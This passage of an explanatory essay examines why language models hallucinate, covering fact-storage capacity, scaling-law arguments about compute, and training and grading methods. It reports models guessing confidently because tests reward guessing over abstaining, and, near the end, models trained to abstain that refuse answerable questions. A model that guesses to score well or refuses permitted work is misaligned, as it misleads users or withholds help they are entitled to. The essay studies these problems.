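Many facts follow from others, so in theory a model can answer more questions than it has stored facts. Wang and colleagues extend their bound to a case in which each stored fact answers ten questions. In the 160-bit example, a model that sees 250 such facts has an error rate of at least 71.6%, compared with at least 88.2% if each fact answers only one question.

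Their experiments show a saving, but a smaller one than theory suggests. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 44.7% when all the answers were independent and 9.1% when each group of ten shared one underlying fact. With 28,672 questions, the rates were 86.6% and 56.3%. In that last case the answers depended on only 2,868 underlying facts, so the error rate should have been below the 44.7% measured with 8,192 independent answers.

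Lu and colleagues found that models often fail to save room by using the relationships between facts. Models that learned to name a company's legal representative, and also to name the company given the representative, needed as much room as if they had learned two unrelated sets of facts. They also saved no room when they learned the longitudes of companies along with the differences between them, which they could have worked out by subtraction. Models did save room when two related facts described the same company in the same direction, such as its type and the code for that type.

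He and colleagues observed a similar weakness in recall. Training their models on facts in one direction, such as who someone's father is, barely improved their answers in the other, such as who the father's child is. The models were better at combining two facts, such as a birthplace and the country it is in. Structure among facts therefore reduces the capacity a model needs in principle, but ordinary training achieves only part of that reduction.

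### Small models, catalogued facts and the long tail

Capacity limits small models. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 530 million facts at 2 bits per parameter and 30 bits per fact, or less than 4% of Wikidata's triples, even if it stored nothing else. But 8 billion parameters would be enough for the 46 million triples that He and colleagues selected, even under the pessimistic assumptions above. A model with a trillion parameters could hold most or all of Wikidata, depending on the assumptions, so for catalogued facts at that scale the harder problem is giving the model enough exposures to each fact.

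A model's accuracy on obscure facts is closely linked to its size. Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions about facts ranging from well-known to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, the size needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months, according to an estimate Li cites. Li concludes that developers can compress skills into fewer parameters, but not arbitrary facts.

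Larger models usually also train on more text with more compute, so the correlation does not prove that smaller models ran out of capacity. Li notes evidence that models with 7 billion parameters also learn facts more effectively than those with 1 billion. A larger model may therefore retain more rare facts because it learns them from fewer mentions, even if a smaller one has unused capacity.

Some of the failures are hard to attribute to a lack of capacity. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real detail of that person's work. Storing 60 bits about each of ten million such researchers would take less than 0.1% of the model's capacity. The 8-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues trained on rewritten documents also outperformed some far larger models on factual questions,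 so those larger models had evidently not used their capacity to store those facts.

However, a model would run out of capacity if it stored every detail of its training text. Suppose that text contains one new 30-bit fact in every 100 tokens. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would then contain 150 billion facts, or 4.5 trillion bits, which is more than twice the capacity of a trillion-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter. The model could store any particular rare fact but not all of them, and a developer cannot know in advance which ones users will ask about. The developer could instead use a larger model, supply the rare facts in external documents, or have the model abstain when it has not stored the answer.

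## The view that training compute is the barrier

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that no affordable amount of computing power will make language models reliable enough for science. They accept that models improve as developers spend more, but calculate that cutting the error tenfold would take at least ten billion times the resources. They base this calculation on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss falls as its parameters, training data or compute grow.

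### How fast loss falls

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law:

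loss = (*X*₀/*X*)^*α*

Here *X* is the amount of a resource, *X*₀ is a constant and *α* is the scaling exponent. The formula applies when no other resource limits the loss. For the number of parameters, *α* was 0.076, so doubling the size of a model cut its loss by about 5%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much of the resource, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/*α*) times as much.

| Resource | Exponent | Multiple that halves the loss | Multiple that cuts it tenfold |
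|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 1,500 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 9,100 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 1.05 million | 10^20 |

Coveney and Succi round the exponents up to 0.1, which they call generous. At 0.1, a tenfold cut in error takes 10^10 times the resources. At 0.05, the exponent they use for power consumption, it takes 10^20 times the power. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Its exponent is 1/2, so a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times the work, and scientists already regard that as slow. In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) calculate that halving the loss at an exponent of 0.1 takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources.

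Coveney and Succi object to the price of further progress in language models. Their example is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor but, by their account, brought no substantial gain in mathematics or science. They don't claim that progress has stopped, and they say language models have not reached a "wall", which they define as a point beyond which more resources make errors worse.

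Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are small. Neural networks can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs where extreme values are much more common, and such outputs take far more data to estimate accurately. Large datasets also contain accidental correlations simply because of their size. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that such a general analysis can predict little numerically, so the argument depends on the measured exponents.

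### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Even a perfect model could not predict text exactly. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and the preceding words don't determine which. Some loss therefore always remains, called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later fits usually include the irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds the same constant for every training algorithm it uses.

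Critics of Coveney and Succi therefore objected that the small exponents come from ignoring this constant. They relied on a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla, in which the exponent for the remaining, reducible part of the loss is about 1/3. Halving that part takes about 8 times the resources (2^3).

A hypothetical example shows how the two exponents are related. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, made up of 1.70 that is irreducible and 0.30 that is reducible, and the exponent for the reducible part is 1/3. A researcher would measure an exponent for the total loss of 1/3 multiplied by the reducible share of 0.15, which is 0.05.

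| Resources | Reducible loss | Total loss | Exponent measured on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.300 | 2.000 | 0.050 |
| 8× | 0.150 | 1.850 | 0.027 |
| 64× | 0.075 | 1.775 | 0.014 |
| 512× | 0.038 | 1.738 | 0.007 |

The first row reproduces the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute. In the later rows the measured exponent shrinks towards zero, even though each eightfold increase in compute still halves the avoidable loss. A small exponent can therefore mean that little avoidable loss is left.

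Succi and colleagues reply that the constant doesn't change their conclusion. They calculate that, for any realistic irreducible loss, the low exponent takes over at sizes far below those of current models. For example, if the constant is 10% of the loss at one unit of resources, the constant dominates beyond 729 units. They say that the loss actually falls slowly, and that this is what matters.

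Their arithmetic matches the table, but their conclusion doesn't follow. In the example, no amount of compute could halve the total loss to 1.00, because 1.70 of it is irreducible, so the figure of 1,024 doesn't measure the compute needed for any achievable result. Only the reducible part can shrink, and its exponent is 1/3 throughout.

They also cite a theory by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. They put *d* at around 100 for language, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and expect even lower exponents for irregular data. But the derivation concerns an error that vanishes as the model grows, so it should apply to the reducible loss. An exponent of 1/3 for that loss would imply that *d* is about 12.

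The figure of 8 applies to parameters and training tokens separately. Each has its own exponent in the Chinchilla fit, so halving the reducible loss requires about eight times as many of each. Training compute is roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so it increases about 64 times (8 × 8).

### Why loss is not an error rate

Factual errors depend on the loss on the few tokens that complete a fact, such as the month in a statement of someone's birthday. Suppose one token in 100 completes a fact and the model gives the right token a probability of 50%. These tokens contribute 0.0069 to an average loss of 2. If the probability rises to 99%, they contribute 0.0001. The average loss falls by about 0.3%, but a model that chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities now gets one fact in 100 wrong instead of one in two.

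With a compute exponent of 0.05, reducing loss by 0.3% takes only about 7% more compute. But a model can achieve that reduction by predicting punctuation or word choice better and still make as many factual errors as before. Total loss therefore cannot be used to estimate how much compute factual accuracy requires.

Coveney and Succi concede part of this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", say that zero loss may not be the best target, and accept that a falling loss may not mean better predictions. They add that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative science. But if loss is only a weak guide to prediction quality, a slow fall in loss is weak evidence of failure, and they derive their multiples from loss exponents rather than measured error rates.

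Irreducible loss does cause one kind of hallucination, the random birthdays that a base model gives to people missing from its training data. No amount of training compute can bring the model's average loss on these birthdays below about 5.9 nats, the loss from giving all 365 days equal probability.

### From compute to right answers

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, directly measured how compute affects hallucination. They trained models of increasing size on text built from a database of linked facts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained, and counted only hallucinations for which the right answer appeared there word for word. On a fixed dataset, larger models and longer training reduced hallucination. Reducing it to 5% or less of the training data took a model about ten times as large as the Chinchilla study recommends,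 and so about ten times the compute.

This result counts against both extremes. Ten times the compute is far less than ten billion times, but a developer who sets a model's size to minimize loss will make it too small for reliable recall. A 5% hallucination rate is also far from negligible. Hron and colleagues also found that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) relates compute to the share of math problems solved. The study tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. As compute increased, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell towards a constant, following a power law whose exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.375 as more attempts were allowed per problem. Many attempts are useful only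 to someone who can recognize the right answer among them.

With a single attempt, the constant was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above e^−2, or about 14%. Later models solve more than 90% of these problems, so the "irreducible" error came from Pythia's design and training data rather than from a limit on language models in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how far ahead such formulas can predict. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. Forecasts from the probability that a model assigned to worked solutions were more stable, and the fitted formula hardly changed over about five orders of magnitude. This supports the point about facts, because that probability measures loss on the answers themselves rather than on text in general.

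### A quintillion parameters

The largest published requirement for factual accuracy comes from Kandpal and colleagues. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, they plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models, which have between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, against the logarithm of model size. A straight line fitted almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98. By extrapolating it, they estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match the accuracy of a strong existing system or of people. The quadrillion (10^15) mentioned earlier is a looser figure from their introduction.

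At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 10^18 parameters would need 2 × 10^19 tokens and about 1.2 × 10^38 FLOP. The comparison was demanding because BLOOM answered closed-book, while the existing system could retrieve documents and the people could see the relevant text. The trend line also extends almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model, much further than the range over which Schaeffer and colleagues found forecasts reliable.

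Later results suggest that a straight line is the wrong shape for such an extrapolation. Li sorted questions into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of several reference models could answer them. Li describes accuracy on each tier as an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as models grow. On the third tier, accuracy rose from near zero for models with under a billion parameters to as much as 97% for the largest open models, a range of about three orders of magnitude in parameter count.

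A line fitted to the flat beginning of the curve gives absurd results. On the sixth tier, accuracy rose by only 7.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5%. Reaching 90% at that rate would take more than 10^21 parameters. But the same model scored 46.4% when Li let it reason before answering, and GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, scored 67.4%. Such a large gain from reasoning is unusual. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion.

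Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a different kind of fact. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results with an automated service, which one of them co-founded. The other four checked a sample by hand and found that the service had never accepted an invented reference. For the 16 models in the main fit, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula was:

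quality = *σ*(1.48 log10(*P*) + 0.46 log10(*S*) − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *σ* converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Quality combines how accurate the details of a reference are with how relevant it is. Smith and colleagues attribute the shape to interference, in which facts overlap because a model stores more of them than it has separate places for. More parameters reduce the overlap, and more mentions of a fact make it easier to distinguish from the facts it overlaps with.

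Larger models invented far fewer references. The service could not confirm 42% of the references from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, 18% from the 70-billion-parameter version and 13% from the 405-billion-parameter one. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median correct reference had 2,419 citations for the smallest model and 806 for the largest.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, though their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure is tens of thousands of times smaller than 10^18 parameters. It also requires extrapolating only about two orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the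 main fit, compared with almost seven for 10^18.

The estimate is rough. The two variables explain only 60% of the variation, and models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality because of how their developers had trained them. The prompt also required ten references and did not allow commentary, so a model that knew only three of the 32 works on a topic had to invent seven references or break the instructions. The figure of 50 trillion parameters is therefore an estimate for the coverage goal, and a model that could stop after three references would need far fewer.

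### What training budgets can buy

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, so training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers now seldom publish such figures, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. Developers have therefore already multiplied training compute by more than 1,024 once, in about five years.

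The next table shows how many years it would take to reach each multiple of training compute if compute grew fivefold every year and if it doubled every year. The figures for the models with 50 trillion and 10^18 parameters are based on 20 tokens per parameter and a starting point of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Aim | Multiple of compute | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve reducible loss, exponent of 1/3 for compute | 8 | 1.3 | 3 |
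| Hallucinate on at most 5% of training data (Hron and colleagues) | 10 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Halve reducible loss, 8× parameters and 8× tokens | 64 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Train 50 trillion parameters (Smith and colleagues) | 600 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Halve total loss, exponent of 0.1 | 1,024 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Halve total loss, exponent of 0.05 | 1.05 million | 8.6 | 20 |
| Cut total loss tenfold, exponent of 0.1 | 10^10 | 14 | 33 |
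| Train 10^18 parameters (Kandpal and colleagues) | 2.4 × 10^11 | 16 | 38 |
| Cut total loss tenfold, exponent of 0.05 | 10^20 | 29 | 66 |

At the recent rate of growth, training compute would increase 1,024-fold in only a little more than four years. But growth at that rate would run into physical and financial limits long before it reached the multiples in the rows further down.

If a training run cost $500 million and drew 200 megawatts, a run 64 times as large would cost $32 billion and draw 13 gigawatts, assuming the same prices and hardware. A run 1,024 times as large would cost about $500 billion and draw 205 gigawatts, or roughly two-fifths of average electricity generation in the United States. A run a million times as large would cost several times the annual output of the world economy. Better chips would help, but even if they did 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each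 year, fivefold annual growth in compute would still require 3.6 times as much power each year.

Text would run short as well. At 20 tokens per parameter, the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of public text is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train. That is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4, or two and a half years of growth at fivefold per year. A model with 50 trillion parameters would need a quadrillion tokens, more than three times the stock. Its developer would have to repeat or rewrite text, or train on fewer tokens per parameter. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce the compute needed but not the shortage of text.

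Better algorithms can replace some of the growth in spending. Ferbach and colleagues developed a training algorithm that reached the same loss as AdamW, a standard algorithm, with up to 1.4 times less compute, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Cutting compute by a factor of 8 would take about six successive improvements of that size, and cutting it by a factor of 1,024 would take about 21. If algorithmic improvements of all kinds cut the compute needed threefold every year while budgets grew fivefold, a combined gain of 1,024 times would take 2.6 years, instead of 4.3 from budget growth alone.

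Such gains may improve factual recall less than they improve loss, because Li found that newer models are not significantly better than older ones of the same size at recalling obscure facts. Better algorithms may still let a model of a given size learn its facts from fewer tokens, and so with less compute.

### Errors that a larger budget leaves

Larger models reduce some kinds of error more than others. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, separates answers that show no grasp of who or what the question is about from answers that get the details wrong. It reports that the first kind of error falls from 55% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in larger commercial models, while errors of detail fall much less. Errors of detail, such as a wrong date in an answer about the right person, are also harder for readers to catch.

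Model size helps least when there is no fact to recall. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models on impossible programming requests, which they should refuse. When the request contradicted a known theoretical limit, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest. When the request named something plausible that does not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. For invented software packages in two popular collections, the largest models still wrote code that relied on the package in 85% of cases.

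The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained in much the same way but at different sizes, both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53%, more often than a coding model with 32 billion parameters. More training compute could teach a model about more real packages, but these will never include a made-up one. To avoid the error, the model has to detect that it has no record of the package and report that instead of guessing.

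## The view that training and evaluation methods are the barrier

A model can answer "I don't know" without learning any additional facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. If so, developers could remove many hallucinations by changing what they reward, without more data or larger models.

In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that identifying its own limits can sometimes be easier for a small model than for a larger one. A model with no ability in Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They also say that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

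### Why a guess never scores worse than abstaining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever *p* is above zero. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses scores nearly three points more on average than one that abstains. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, blind guessing earns about 25 points.

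Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other guesses when unsure. The second model outscores the first on every test that scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs pass a set of tests. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but the grading guide suggests that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Four of the ten use a language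 model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as right. The survey shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond to it.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then:

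*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Answering raises the expected score only if *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*, the confidence target. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a target of two-thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, it loses 0.2 points on average.

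Several Indian entrance examinations penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also built such penalties into specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, and to state the confidence target in each question. No single model is best when the target is unstated, because a cautious model does better under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty. Stating the target lets the same model adapt to each one, and testers can then check whether its accuracy and error rate change as they should when the target rises.

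A confidence target limits errors but doesn't eliminate them. A model could follow the 75% rule perfectly and still be wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions it answers. Limiting it to one error in a million answers would require a penalty of 999,999 points for each wrong answer.

Mistakes in the answer key also limit how high a target can go. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty. If the grader rejected right answers to those questions, a model that was always right would average 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70 points per question at a 90% target, where a wrong answer loses 9 points. At a 97% target it would average zero, and above that it would score higher by abstaining on every question. Testing for very low error rates therefore requires somebody to check the answer key and make it much more accurate.

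### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

The two OpenAI models mentioned earlier, which had similar accuracy but very different error rates, were o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, released with the model, describes gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. The two models' results also show how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule. The first three rows of the table give figures from Kalai and colleagues' comparison of the models on SimpleQA, and the other rows are calculated from those figures.

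| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Error rate when answering | 76% | 54% |
| Guessing rate | 99% | 33% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, 50% target | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, 75% target | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores higher if wrong answers aren't penalized, but the newer one scores higher at any target above about 4%. At targets of 50% and 75%, a model that always abstained would outscore both. This scoring is harsh because SimpleQA doesn't specify a target, and either model might have abstained more often if it had.

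Answering fewer questions explains only part of the newer model's lower error rate. If o4-mini had answered a random 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. The newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it was better at choosing what to answer, knew more, or both. The comparison doesn't show which, because OpenAI may have changed more than the incentives between the two models. More than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong.

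### How post-training can teach a model to guess

Fine-tuning can encourage guessing even if every training answer is correct. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning on facts that a model did not already know. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucinations first became less common and later more common. A likely explanation is that a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns both the facts and the habit of answering.

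Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *TruthRL*. They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised the average closed-book error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 53.1% to 75.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%, and the model stopped abstaining.

Reinforcement learning can also discourage abstention. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, the model writes several replies to each question and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, a wrong answer and an abstention both receive −1, so training does not favour the abstention over the wrong answer. It does favour a right answer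 over an abstention, even if the answer was a lucky guess. In their experiments with this reward, abstention soon almost disappeared.

### Rewards for abstaining

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for an abstention from −1 to 0, so abstaining now earns more than a wrong answer but still less than a right one. The table shows closed-book averages for Llama 3.1 8B across the four question sets.

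| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

The three-way reward cut the error rate by about two-thirds compared with the right-or-wrong reward, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the error rate fell from 70.6% to 12.9% and accuracy fell from 28.6% to 18.6%. The models, questions and training method were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that incentives matter. It also supports the claim that the change requires no new facts.

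The third row of the table, R-Tuning, shows why a high abstention rate is not enough. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each training question. If none was right, they made "I don't know" the correct answer for fine-tuning. The resulting model abstained almost as often as the one trained with the three-way reward, but it was no better than the original model at choosing when to abstain, and its remaining answers were no more reliable.

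The size of the reward for abstaining sets an implicit confidence target. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with Llama on CRAG, this time supplying documents that might contain the answer.

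| Reward for abstaining | Implied target | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100, 50% target | Points per 100, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. Their measure lets each right answer cancel one wrong answer, which is equivalent to a 50% target. At a 75% target, the model trained with the higher reward for abstaining does best. A developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give errors before choosing the reward, and a model trained for one target may do badly at another.

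### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that reports a probability with each answer could serve users with different targets, because each user or program could ignore answers below its own threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the following reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. In general, if the answer has probability *p* of being right, stating *p* gives the highest possible average reward, *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

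Not every measure of confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, the same answer with honest confidence would score about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The model would therefore do better by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that low confidence would often be justified. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, which covered obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error, in the table below, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence.

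| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The trained model's replies averaged 249 tokens instead of 92 because it wrote out its reasons for doubt. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip that step, replies averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward rather than the longer replies.

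Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained poor. A gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is large enough to make a confidence target ineffective. If a model's stated confidence is 75% but only 54% of its answers are right, it loses an average of 0.84 points per answer at a 75% target. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

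Damani and colleagues briefly fine-tuned one variant on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty before training it on mathematics. On unfamiliar datasets, this variant had better calibration but lower accuracy. Its calibration error was 0.18, and its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The researchers suggest the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

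### Whether models can tell what they know

Good calibration does not guarantee useful abstention. A model that is right on 62% of questions and reports 62% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. At a 75% target, it would abstain on every question. This is one sense in which calibration is easier than accuracy, as Kalai and colleagues claim, but calibration is not enough for a model that must also answer questions.

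Abstention is useful only if a model tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored 0.50 on HotpotQA, so its stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to withhold. The Brier reward raised the score to 0.69, but many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

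A model may have more information about its limits than its replies show. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for such information in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that did not contain the answer.

Just before each model began its reply, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the scores favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%).

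Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that pushed towards abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the components that pushed towards abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models favoured answering from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions on which they favoured abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

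Nguyen and colleagues got better results when, instead of strengthening the components, they trained a small separate network to decide from the components' activity whether to answer. Correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained usable information that they did not use, as the incentives view predicts. However, the same figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions the system would answer fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, not from avoiding hallucinations.

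The network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two question sets not used in its training. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not show whether the same components can identify a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, such as when someone's birthday is. For facts that appear only once in the training data, a developer needs that ability to escape the singleton bound without losing the facts that the model did learn.

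### Refusing too much, and what users want

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions that it could answer. R-Tuning is the clearest example. Wei and colleagues tested it on school-level mathematics problems, although the training questions were about facts. The model got 83.0% right before R-Tuning, but afterward it got only 2.4% right and abstained on 91.3%. When trained with the three-way reward instead, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%. Over-refusal is therefore a serious risk of some methods, but it is not inevitable with all of them.

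Telling a model to abstain may also be enough in easy cases. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, 40 of which they should have declined because the evidence was missing or contradictory. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 30% to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten answerable questions. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, still hallucinated on 6% of all questions. The test is too small to estimate how common over-refusal is. A model can also detect a missing answer more easily in a short passage than in its own parameters.

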